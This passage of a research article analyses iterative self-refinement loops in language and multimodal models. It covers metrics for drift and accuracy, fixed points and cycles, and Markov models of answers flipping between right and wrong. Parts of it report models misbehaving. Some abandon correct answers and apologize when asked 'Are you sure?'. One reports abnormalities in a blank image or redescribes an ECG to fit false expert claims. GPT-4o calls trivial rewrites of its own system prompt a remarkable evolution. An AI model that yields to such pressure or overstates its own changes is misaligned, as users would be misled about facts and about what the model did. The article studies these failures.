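That is the extreme case. Unrelated changes in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be closer to steps that are each at right angles to all the earlier ones. With five such steps, the cosine between the first and last answers is $0.99^5$, or 0.95, an angle of 18 degrees. If the answers alternate between two versions, they never move more than one step from the first. Round-to-round similarity is the same in all three cases.

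The fall in reference similarity in the six-round experiment, from 0.887 to 0.854, is small on this scale. If these averages belonged to one answer, its angle from the reference would grow from 27.5 to 31.4 degrees. A single step between two answers with a cosine of 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees, could account for all of that increase of under 4 degrees. One step of that size directly away from the reference would lower the similarity to about 0.81.

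Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tracked both kinds of movement in text-only tasks. With $V(t)$ for the embedding of the answer in round $t$, they computed

$$\text{distance from the first answer} = 1 - \cos(V(1), V(t)), \qquad \text{step size} = 1 - \cos(V(t-1), V(t)).$$

Four models revised their own answers over 12 rounds. On research ideas, the changes between rounds were largest in the first few rounds and small by round 5. Even so, when the prompt asked for more novelty, Claude Sonnet 4 ended at a cosine distance of 0.73 from its first idea (a cosine similarity of 0.27). This isn't a failure, since the prompt asked for novelty, but it shows that modest changes between rounds can add up to a large one.

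With code, by contrast, the embeddings of successive programs barely moved while correctness fell sharply, so embedding similarity alone would not have revealed the decline. Claude's first programs passed their tests 90% of the time under a prompt that asked for speed, and the pass rates of the stronger models often fell to nearly zero by round 4. In each round, the model saw only its last output and an instruction to improve it, without the original task, so some of these failures probably came from requirements that were no longer in the input.

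### What averages hide

If average reference similarity falls by 0.033, every answer may have lost 0.033 through slightly different wording. Or four answers in a hundred may have lost about 0.8 each because they turned into refusals or descriptions of the wrong thing, while the other 96 stayed the same. The second case is much worse for a user, and the two need different remedies. A histogram of the changes would show which one happened.

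A change in an answer's length can shift the average similarity score even when its accuracy doesn't change. If a model shortens "the pears cost 2.70 a kilo" to "2.70", its ROUGE-L score against the full sentence drops from 1 to 0.29, because recall falls to one word in six. A false caption that changed only one word of the original would score 0.83. Answers get longer just as often. In Javaji and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B's research ideas were over 16 times longer in round 12 than in round 1 under one of the prompts, and they contained almost no new phrases.

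An average can also hide differences between conditions. The same model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems, averaged over five prompts, rose from 6.9% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 12. Final accuracy was near 82% with the prompt that asked for more detail on each step, near 34% with "improve it", and at or below 22% with two others.

Accuracy can hide movement, too. In an invented test with 100 questions, suppose the model does this between rounds 1 and 2:

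| | Right in round 2 | Wrong in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in round 1** | 52 | 8 |
| **Wrong in round 1** | 8 | 32 |

Accuracy is 60% in both rounds, so a chart of it would not show that the model replaced 8 correct answers with wrong ones.

### Checking correctness in every round

A sound measurement of refinement therefore scores correctness in each round, with similarity as a supplement. For labels, prices and other short answers this means plain accuracy. For descriptions it means checking one claim at a time, as Ye and colleagues do with a measure called DCScore. A language model splits the caption into its smallest self-contained claims, and GPT-4o then looks at the image and answers yes or no for each of them. Let $N$ be the number of claims in the caption, $T$ the number that are true, $O$ the number of claims in the reference, $Q$ the number that the two texts share, and $E$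 the number of true claims that the reference lacks. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{Q + E}{O + E}.$$

Suppose a caption claims that there are pears on the stall, that a card stands in front of them, that they lie in a wooden crate and that they cost 2.10 a kilo. All but the price are true. The reference makes five claims, including the pears and the card but not the crate. Precision is 3/4. Recall is (2 + 1)/(5 + 1), with the crate counted as an additional true claim, and F1 is 0.60. If the next round corrects only the price, precision rises to 1, recall to 4/6 and F1 to 0.80. The same correction would change the letter-bigram score of the price caption by 0.04.

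Recall also gives credit for a true detail that the reference omits, which matters when the reference is another model's description. The full DCScore averages this F1 with a second one that covers only the claims that directly describe the image. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the next best measure. Its weak point is the checker model, which will approve the wrong price if it reads the handwritten 7 as a 1.

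Counts of changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right should accompany the accuracy figures. The change in accuracy is their difference divided by the number of questions:

$$A_{t+1} - A_t = \frac{(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - (\text{right} \to \text{wrong})}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

Only the questions whose verdict changed show whether a round helps or hurts, and there may be few of them. If 30 verdicts change in a test with 1,000 questions, 18 for the worse and 12 for the better, the split is about one standard deviation from even, which is weak evidence of harm despite the size of the test.

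Counts of answers that refinement spoils (right to wrong) or repairs (wrong to right) need a baseline, because answers also change when the model simply answers again. Suppose the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $q_i$ each time it starts from scratch. If it answers twice independently, the first answer is right and the second wrong with probability $q_i(1 - q_i)$, and the reverse is equally likely. If $q_i$ is 0.8 for every question, repetition would be expected to spoil 16% of the answers and repair 16%, so a refinement loop that spoils 8% is more stable than repetition. Because repetition spoils and repairs equally many answers on average, chance cannot account for a clear imbalance between the two.

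Several independent answers to each question provide this baseline, as well as the baseline for round-to-round similarity that the six-round experiment lacked. Voting over as many of these answers as the loop has rounds also shows what the same computing time would have achieved without refinement. A tester can also run the later rounds' instruction without the earlier answer, to separate the effect of that answer from the effect of the instruction's new wording.

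## Why answers stop changing

The answers in the six-round experiment had largely settled by round 3. When a model repeatedly rewrites its own text, the text often stops changing, with or without images, and most of the evidence on why comes from text-only experiments.

### The loop as a map

Only the previous answer changes from round to round, so the loop is a map $F$ from texts to texts, which the software applies over and over:

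$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t), \qquad F(y) = M(\text{image}, \text{question}, y).$$

An exact fixed point is a text $y^*$ that the model returns word for word, so $F(y^*) = y^*$. A cycle of period 2 is a pair of different texts $a$ and $b$ with $F(a) = b$ and $F(b) = a$. In the fruit stall example, "2.10 a kilo" is a fixed point if the model returns it unchanged. The prices 2.70 and 2.10 form a cycle if each round of refinement replaces one with the other.

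If the software always picked the most likely token, and rounding errors never interfered, every loop would end in a fixed point or a cycle. A cap on length leaves only finitely many possible answers, so some answer must eventually recur, and from then on the sequence repeats. But there are so many possible 256-token texts that this guarantee doesn't explain why loops settle within a few rounds. It also doesn't apply to loops that pass on the whole history, because no two rounds have the same input.

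With random sampling, an answer is a fixed point only to a degree, because the model returns it unchanged with some probability, which falls as the answer gets longer. A model that copies each token with probability 0.99 reproduces a 10-token answer exactly 90% of the time, but a 250-token answer only 8% of the time.

Researchers also use approximate fixed points. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a text as settled when two revisions in a row each have a normalized edit distance below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3%. By that standard, an answer longer than 50 characters can still count as settled if one digit of a price changes in every round.

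### Why a model repeats an answer in its input

A language model predicts each token from its whole input, and a passage that appears there once becomes more likely to appear again. This happens partly because of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, examined such heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct during long conversations. In 759 cases where a head retrieved an earlier passage, the continuation of that passage had a logit (the model's raw score) on average 3.92 higher than matched controls, which makes it about $e^{3.92} \approx 50$ times as probable. The continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of the cases. So when a model revising its answer writes "the pears cost", the price in its previous answer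 becomes much more likely.

Seeing an earlier answer also raises a model's confidence in it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) put 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Without new information in the second prompt, the model never changed an answer it could see, but it did change some hidden ones. Across all conditions, including those with advice from a supposed second model, it changed 13.1% of the visible answers and 32.5% of the hidden ones. Showing the first answer raised the probability the model gave to that choice by 0.21. This increase was overconfidence, because the model's confidence had been almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden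 and there was no advice.

Plain copying doesn't account for this. In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own visible answers only 8.8% of the time. It evidently rereads the question and drops answers that are easy to identify as wrong. An error such as a misread handwritten digit is more likely to survive because the model has no clear grounds for rejecting it.

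The prompt can also make answers stop changing. Wu and colleagues instructed the model to leave a sentence unchanged if it is already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. A model that follows these instructions should reach a fixed point quickly.

### Fifty abstracts that settled

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the machine learning conference ICML 2025, ten times each. In every round, the model received the paper's title and the latest version of the abstract. They asked it to make the writing clearer and more concise without changing any claims, methods, results or numbers. They ran the loop at the default temperature and at temperature 0, with explicit reasoning switched off.

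| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached an approximate fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Mean time to reach it, in revisions | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Returned unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Mean time until that happened, in revisions | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Mean edit distance in the last revision | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |
| Unchanged in the last revision | 56% | 92% |

At temperature 0, the mean edit distance fell from 0.0592 in the first revision to 0.0003 in the last. All 50 abstracts (100%) reached an exact fixed point, where a revision returned the text unchanged, but only 46 (92%) stayed unchanged in the last revision. A deterministic model that returns a text unchanged once would do so every time, so the model was not truly deterministic even at temperature 0.

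At the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted the mean edit size with

$$\Delta_t \approx A e^{-kt} + c, \qquad A = 0.0585, \quad k = 0.923, \quad c = 0.0070,$$

where $t = 0$ is the first revision. Since $e^{-0.923}$ is about 0.40, the part of the edit above the floor $c$ shrinks by 60% each time. The curve gives 0.066 for the first revision, then 0.030, 0.016 and 0.011. In an abstract of 1,400 characters, the floor would be about ten characters per revision, roughly one word. The fit is close ($R^2 = 0.990$), but a curve with three free parameters will follow most smoothly falling series of ten averages. Wu and colleagues treat it as a description of the data and not as a law.

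As a quality check, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 run. It preferred the tenth revision in all ten cases and gave every version full marks for technical fidelity. On a five-point scale, the mean score for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0, and conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0. Most of the gain in these two scores came after the first revision, when the model was changing the text very little. The size of the improvement is therefore doubtful, since a judge that favored the latest version would give similar scores. The evidence that the meaning survived is also weak, because it comes from one model's ratings of ten abstracts.

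Even so, it would not be surprising if the meaning survived, because every fact in the abstract is in the text that the model is editing, and the instruction forbids changing the facts. A model that copies what it sees will therefore get them right. In the price-card loop, the fact is in the photograph, and copying the previous answer is correct only if the model originally read the card correctly. The abstracts also have no independent reference answer. If an author had reported a false result, a loop that preserved meaning would have kept it through all ten revisions and still received a perfect fidelity score.

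Models can corrupt facts that are already in the text when a task requires heavy rewriting. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and pairs of editing instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category and then merged them back into one. After 20 edits, even the three strongest models had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. The score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 96.8% after two edits to 80.9% after 18 and was still 80.9% after 20, so the damage may have been leveling off.

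Laban and colleagues scored the documents by extracting their contents, such as the ingredients and quantities in a recipe. General similarity measures and a GPT-5.4 judge explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores. The abstracts could therefore contain small factual changes that neither the edit distance nor the Gemini judge would reveal.

### Loops that alternate

The abstracts could stop changing because the prompt allowed the model to leave them as they were. A prompt to paraphrase requires a change every round, and it leads to cycles. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. From early on, each version resembled the one from two rounds before. In one example, GPT-4o-mini described the filibuster in the US Senate as a "safeguard" in round 7,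 a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9. Wang and colleagues measure this pattern with $\tau$, which is 1 minus the average normalized edit distance between each text and the text two rounds before it. A loop that alternates perfectly between two texts scores 1.

On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60. GPT-4o's score means that its texts two rounds apart differed by 0.19 on average, whereas a single direct paraphrase typically differs from its source by 0.68.

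The text alternates between two versions because each is a paraphrase of the one before, so the earlier version is a valid answer to the new request, and its wording already has a high probability under the model. When the prompt included the last two versions and required something different from both, the loop moved to a cycle of three. Switching between models or prompts did not break the pattern, and neither did raising the temperature, unless it was high enough to make the text nonsense. The procedure encouraged repetition because each round passed on the most probable of ten candidates. Passing on a random candidate instead weakened the cycle.

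Asking for polishing, a request close to self-refinement, produced the same pattern ($\tau = 0.86$). In such a loop, the similarity between successive answers can stay well below 1 even after the loop stops producing anything new, so a program that waited for two successive answers to match would never stop.

Whether a loop seems to alternate also depends on the measure used to compare its outputs. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, tracked loops with sentence embeddings and found no cycles. Under a paraphrasing prompt, the texts settled into one region of the embedding space. This need not contradict the result of Wang and colleagues, since two paraphrases of a sentence have similar embeddings even if they share few words. When the prompt told the same model to negate each text, Tacheny found no stable region.

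Loops that pass through images also settle. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) studied a loop that alternates between generating a picture and describing it, and found that the similarity between successive pictures was generally above 0.75 from the second pass onward. In *Saying the Unsaid* (2025), a game of telephone with GPT-4o's image generator ended at a dog in a frame. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model associates dogs more strongly with frames than with televisions. If so, the final picture reflects the model's associations more than the picture that started the game.

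### Settled on the wrong answer

In 12-round experiments, Javaji and colleagues found a pattern they call converge, drift, collapse. A model quickly adopts a plausible answer, moves away from the original aim over the next rounds, and ends in a stable state that is no longer useful. By the end, research ideas had become repetitive or absurd, and programs had grown without getting better. Under vague prompts, code from Claude Sonnet 4 ended up over 40 times as long as its first version. In mathematics, the models confidently defended flawed arguments.

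One idea began as a swarm of small robots that follow and map ocean currents, and Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to make it more novel and surprising. By round 3 the idea involved quantum-entangled organisms, and by round 12 it described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A judge model's feasibility score fell from 5 out of 10 to 1 by round 3, and its originality score rose from 6 to 9. Both scores then stayed the same while the text kept changing.

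In one mathematics problem, an answer settles twice. The task is to join any two whole numbers from 1 to $n$ whose sum is a perfect square, and find the smallest $n$ from which all the numbers stay connected. The correct answer is 14. With 13 numbers, 2, 7 and 9 are joined only to one another. Adding 14 connects them to the rest, since 2 + 14 = 16 and 11 + 14 = 25.

| Rounds | Claude Sonnet 4's answer | Verdict |
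|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 15 | Wrong |
| 3–6 | 14 | Right |
| 7–12 | 15 | Wrong |

The model gave the right answer, 14, for four rounds and listed the connecting paths, but it rejected 14 in round 7 and never returned to it. Its longest run of unchanged answers was wrong. The model's text gave no reliable signal of when to stop, so it is unclear whether any stopping rule could have picked out round 5.

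*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) isolates the effect of new information. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 144 ten-round sequences on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In one condition, the model saw only its last output and an instruction to improve or correct it. In the other, it also received one outside check in round 3, such as a calculation or a verified fact, and then continued as before.

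Without the check, the mean edit distance between rounds fell by 55%, from 0.193 early on to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini. On arithmetic and code, where correctness could be tested, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, and wrong answers persisted as the changes got smaller. With the check, the edit distance rose by 28%, from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.190 in round 4.

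This increase is in how much the text changed. DeVilling reports no matching gain in accuracy, so it doesn't show that the check corrected anything. The models were also instructed not to add new information, which by itself would keep the changes small. Many sequences did not fully settle. With a threshold of 0.05, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 sequences without a check reached a plateau.

DeVilling argues that a loop without outside evidence faces a structural limit, because the model can only reword what it already has. An accompanying post, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, makes the narrower claim that such loops predictably stall, and notes that the experiment does not show that reflection is useless. The narrower claim fits the other evidence better. A mathematics problem already contains everything needed to solve it, so more computation can find an answer that the first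 attempt missed. In Javaji and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over 12 rounds with no outside help, and most of the new correct solutions appeared in rounds 8 to 12, even though mathematics was the domain where successive answers were most alike. Small changes between rounds are therefore not a reliable sign that the model has run out of useful changes.

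As with the mathematics problem, the photograph showing the price on the card is in the input in every round, so the model could correct a misreading if it uses the image again instead of just relying on its last answer.

### Models that decide when to stop

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, the models decided when a text had settled, whereas researchers made that judgment in the experiments described so far. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and tested each draft in trial conversations. They could declare at any point that no further change would help. Each model had three runs with an instruction to improve itself, three with an instruction to make itself happier, and three with no goal. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

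| Model | Runs in which it declared convergence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 11% |

All six models had the same tools and started from an empty prompt, so the differences come mostly from the models. The instruction also mattered, since models stopped in 15 of the 18 runs with no goal but in only 7 of the 18 runs that asked for improvement, the instruction closest to a refinement prompt.

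Claude Opus tested each version in about 14 trial conversations and discarded 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o used about three and discarded 4%. GPT-4o may have kept proposing changes because it rejected so few of them.

One GPT-4o run, allowed to continue to version 101 of its prompt, still did not stop. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. From version 49 to 50, GPT-4o mostly swapped adjectives and labels, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded", and described the result as a remarkable evolution. In blind comparisons of answers written under successive versions, the judge could not reliably tell them apart in any of 20 cases, so the rewording had hardly changed the model's behavior.

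GPT-5.1's continued revisions made the results worse. The judge preferred the older version in 8 of 18 comparisons and the newer one in 3. These verdicts are rough because they came from the same models that had written the prompts and were based on one answer per version.

### Closed loops over hundreds of rounds

Kong and colleagues ran much longer loops, in which three copies of a model talked to one another with no set topic or outside input. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each had three conversations of 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stopped changing, which Kong and colleagues call semantic collapse. Over the last 500 rounds, the average cosine distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, varied more in meaning. The same slowdown in semantic change appeared when a single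 model received its own output, so it doesn't require several speakers.

None of the 13 kinds of intervention tested, including different prompts, mixed groups of models, random disturbances and retraining for diversity, reliably restored a wider range of meaning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, while the semantic distance of its output from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Conversations from the retrained model differed more from one another, but only because each degenerated into its own repeated nonsense.

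These conversations show that where a loop settles depends on the model. A classifier could still identify which model had written the late rounds, and the models moved in different directions on some dimensions. For example, DeepSeek-V3's text shifted toward collectivism and Phi-4's toward individualism. The conversations had no right answer, so they don't directly measure accuracy.

Bayes' rule gives the value of settling as evidence that an answer is right:

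$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{settled})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{settled})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{settled} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{settled} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

If a loop always settles, as it did for all 50 abstracts, settling gives no information about whether an answer is right. A model whose final answers are right 60% of the time will also be right on 60% of its settled answers. Settling is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers settle more often than wrong ones. This has to be measured for each model, prompt and temperature, because each can affect whether or how soon a loop settles. Claude always stopped on a task where GPT-4o almost never did, Tacheny's paraphrasing prompt led to a stable region where the negation prompt did not, and temperature 0 nearly halved the time GPT-5.5 took to return an abstract unchanged.

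## How answers lose accuracy from one round to the next

In the six-round experiment, the answers settled while their average similarity to the references fell. Simple arithmetic shows that a loop can also settle while its answers become less accurate in the strict sense.

### Two rates and where they lead

Suppose that in each round a right answer turns wrong with probability $a$ and a wrong answer turns right with probability $b$. If $A_t$ is the accuracy in round $t$, then

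$$A_{t+1} = (1-a)\,A_t + b\,(1-A_t).$$

Accuracy stops changing when a round spoils as many answers as it repairs. That happens at the level $A^*$, and every round multiplies the distance from this level by $1-a-b$:

$$A^* = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad A_t = A^* + (1-a-b)^{t-1}(A_1 - A^*).$$

Suppose each round makes a right answer wrong with probability $a = 0.10$ and a wrong answer right with probability $b = 0.15$. If 80% of first answers are right, accuracy falls to 75% in round 2 and 71% in round 3, and approaches 60% over further rounds. Accuracy falls even though wrong answers are more likely to change, because there are four times as many right answers at the start. Out of 100 questions, 8 of the 80 right answers become wrong in round 2 and 3 of the 20 wrong ones become right. With the same rates, a model that started at 40% would rise toward 60%.

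At 60%, accuracy stays constant but individual answers keep changing, because each round makes 6 of the 60 right answers wrong and corrects 6 of the 40 wrong ones. The answers settle only if the rates of both changes fall. The table compares constant rates with rates that halve every round.

| Round | Accuracy, constant rates | Right/wrong changes per 100 | Accuracy, halving rates | Right/wrong changes per 100 |
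|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | – | 80.0% | – |
| 2 | 75.0% | 11.0 | 75.0% | 11.0 |
| 3 | 71.3% | 11.3 | 73.1% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 68.4% | 11.4 | 72.3% | 2.8 |
| 6 | 64.7% | 11.7 | 71.7% | 0.7 |
| Long run | 60.0% | 12.0 | 71.6% | 0 |

When the rates halve each round, the loop converges and accuracy levels off near 72%, eight points below the first answers. More than half of this loss occurs in round 2, and later rounds do not reverse it. Tracking only how much the answers change would show the loop steadily stabilizing but would not reveal the loss.

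The rates could plausibly fall even if the model and the prompt stay the same. The model changes its unstable answers early, so a growing share of the remaining answers are ones it tends to copy.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often a single revision corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, using 29 open models and three text benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B initially got 17.4% of a set of school mathematics problems right. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, raising its accuracy by 25.5 points. On yes/no questions about short texts, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. It had started at 89%, and at these rates revision lowers accuracy when the initial accuracy is above about 87%.

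When a model is more accurate to begin with, spoiling a smaller share of its right answers is enough to lower its accuracy. With the same repair rate, a model that starts at 95% accuracy gets worse if revision spoils more than 1.8% of its right answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark that Zhang tested.

### A chain fitted to repeated questioning

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) fitted a Markov chain, a process with fixed rates of moving between states, to models that faced the same challenge repeatedly. After a multiple-choice question, they sent nine identical follow-ups, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", without new information. They estimated the rates $a$ and $b$ from 80% of the questions and simulated accuracy on the rest.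 For mathematical word problems under "Think again", the simulated accuracy in the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Model and follow-up | First answer | Lowest accuracy in ten turns | Long-run change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, "Think again" | 30.3% | 24.6% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, "Are you sure?" | 31.6% | 26.8% | −5.8 |
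| GPT-4.1-nano, "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 19.1% | −9.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "Think again" | 40.7% | 30.1% | −9.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 36.4% | −15.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "You are wrong" | 41.0% | 29.1% | −11.1 |

The last column gives a rough estimate, from the fitted chain, of the long-run loss in accuracy. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the predicted loss is three times the largest loss that occurred in ten turns. In four of the six rows, accuracy at some point dropped further than the predicted long-run loss, partly because it fluctuated from turn to turn.

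These two models also had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, a format poorly suited to mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned step by step and received a reworded version of the question with each follow-up. Its accuracy still fell from about 81% to 72.5% under "Think again" and to 50.0% under "You are wrong".

Accuracy rose in one case. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10% and gained roughly two points over the turns. He et al. suspect random switching, and the chain supports this explanation. With five options, a model that abandons its answer with probability $s$ and picks another at random has $a = s$ and $b = s/4$, so its accuracy tends to 20% for any $s > 0$. A small gain on a very hard test may therefore come from random switching alone.

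Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, arrived at the same formula and used it to explain improvement. They fed back only the latest answer, estimated the rates from one round, and predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models on eight text benchmarks. Measured accuracy followed the predictions closely, rising toward the ceiling $b/(a+b)$ without passing it. When they varied the initial accuracy, the final accuracy was the same. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states to work out when further rounds are worth running.

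The chain can describe a rise or a fall in accuracy, but it does not explain why the rates differ. One visible difference between the two studies is that Yang and colleagues asked the question again, while He and colleagues sent a message that cast doubt on the answer.

### A request to reconsider as a sign of error

Asking a language model "Are you sure?" can make its answers less accurate. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 this question after it answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions. Accuracy dropped from about 70% to about 45% after one follow-up and stayed there. One possible explanation is that models learn from text written by people, who rarely ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they believe.

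About 32.5% of the answers changed from right to wrong and about 12.5% from wrong to right. If these are shares of all questions, $a$ is about 0.46 and $b$ about 0.42, and accuracy in the chain tends to 47%. Because $a + b$ is close to 1, accuracy gets almost all the way there in a single round, which matches the sudden drop and the flat line after it.

Every reply to "Are you sure?" began with an apology, even when the first answer was correct. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose the option that Canada is not part of the UK. After the follow-up, it apologized for the confusion and chose the opposite option. Once the model has apologized for an error, a different answer is the natural continuation.

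Krishna and colleagues then reworded the follow-up. When they simply repeated the question, accuracy rose over the rounds from 69.1% to 74.2%, and the share of replies that began with an apology fell to 44%. When they asked the model to collect relevant facts and refine its answer, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.7%, and the apologies disappeared. Voting over independent samples reached only about 66%, so extra computing alone does not account for the gains. The apology can't be the whole explanation either, because accuracy rose just as much when 44% of replies still began with one. The experiment used one model from 2023, so it is uncertain whether newer models would gain as much.

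As a control, He and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash the same 500 mathematics questions nine times without any follow-up message, and accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise the same first answers to yes/no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch led the models to change additional answers, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

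When a question includes an image, asking a model to reconsider can change what it reports seeing. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, gave a leading multimodal model 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, each with an image such as an electrocardiogram or a radiograph. They then repeated one sentence ten times, asking whether the model was sure and telling it to reconsider carefully. The model changed 62.5% of its answers after the first request, and over the ten turns it changed its answer 7.4 times on average.

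In a variant of the test, a white rectangle replaced the image. For one ECG question, the model first wrote, correctly, that the picture was empty. After the first request, it described an irregular heart rhythm. Two turns later, it wrote that it had perhaps tried to see something that was not there, but it still gave another answer. Its answer changed in all ten turns, and some of these changes may have resulted from repeating the same sentence to it ten times.

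Another message claimed that three specialists had agreed on a wrong option. It overturned 94.4% of the answers at the first attempt, always in favor of the option it named, and the model then mostly kept the new answer. With the real ECG from the same question, the model had read the trace correctly and explicitly ruled out the specialists' option, but after the message it redescribed the trace to fit that option. This loop converges quickly on a wrong answer and a wrong description of the picture. Because the message is false external feedback, the result shows how much outside pressure can change a model's answers, but not how a model treats its own text.

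Felizzi and colleagues also report that 99 of 100 answer changes were for the worse. The model had answered these questions correctly in every earlier trial, so, as they acknowledge, there was almost nothing to repair. The figure shows how easily the model gives up correct answers, but it cannot be compared with a repair rate.

### What free-form answers pick up

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which is either right or wrong, a paragraph can gain a mistake while the rest stays true. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in both formats, some about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to and some from TruthfulQA. For up to five rounds, they showed each model its earlier answers and told it to review them.

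In free text, accuracy rose in the first round or two and then leveled off or declined. Early revisions often repaired mistakes, while later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. With fixed options, the models seldom changed their answers, so they kept the right ones and rarely recovered from a wrong first choice. In free text, both $a$ and $b$ are high, and the balance between them shifts toward errors over the rounds, which a chain with constant rates cannot reproduce.

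Fixed options do not guarantee stable answers, though. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also choosing among options when they changed their answers in response to "Are you sure?" The answers in this study were probably more stable partly because the instruction to review earlier responses was milder.

Rahmani and colleagues attribute the late errors to semantic drift, meaning revisions that move away from the question. This is an interpretation, because they scored whole answers as right or wrong and did not track which statements each round added. Most of their accuracy curves are also nearly flat after the first revision.

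Captions provide more direct evidence that longer text brings more errors. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found that InstructBLIP, one of the model families in the six-round experiment, invented objects (mentioned ones not in the image) about ten times as often in long captions as in short ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that invented objects become more frequent toward the end of a caption and real ones less frequent. In that study, removing invented objects from the second sentence made them less likely to appear in later sentences.

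These captions came from single passes. In a refinement loop, a caption that mentions an invented crate becomes part of the next round's input, much as an early sentence in a caption becomes input for later ones. If the effect carries over, one invented detail in round 2 makes others more likely in round 3.

Longer descriptions are more likely to contain an error, even if one error does not lead to others. If each claim is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a description with 5 claims has no errors 77% of the time, and one with 15 claims 46% of the time. On average, 95% of the claims are true in both cases. As descriptions grew, a test that fails any answer with an error would therefore show a steep decline in accuracy, while a test that scores each claim separately would show none. Which result matters depends on whether a single false statement makes the description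 useless.

### The image loses ground to the text

As a model writes, it assigns an attention weight to every earlier token. These weights add up to 1, so a larger share for the text leaves less for the image. With $n$ tokens in the context, the average weight is $1/n$. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the image's total share tends to shrink as text accumulates, unless the model concentrates its attention more sharply on the image.

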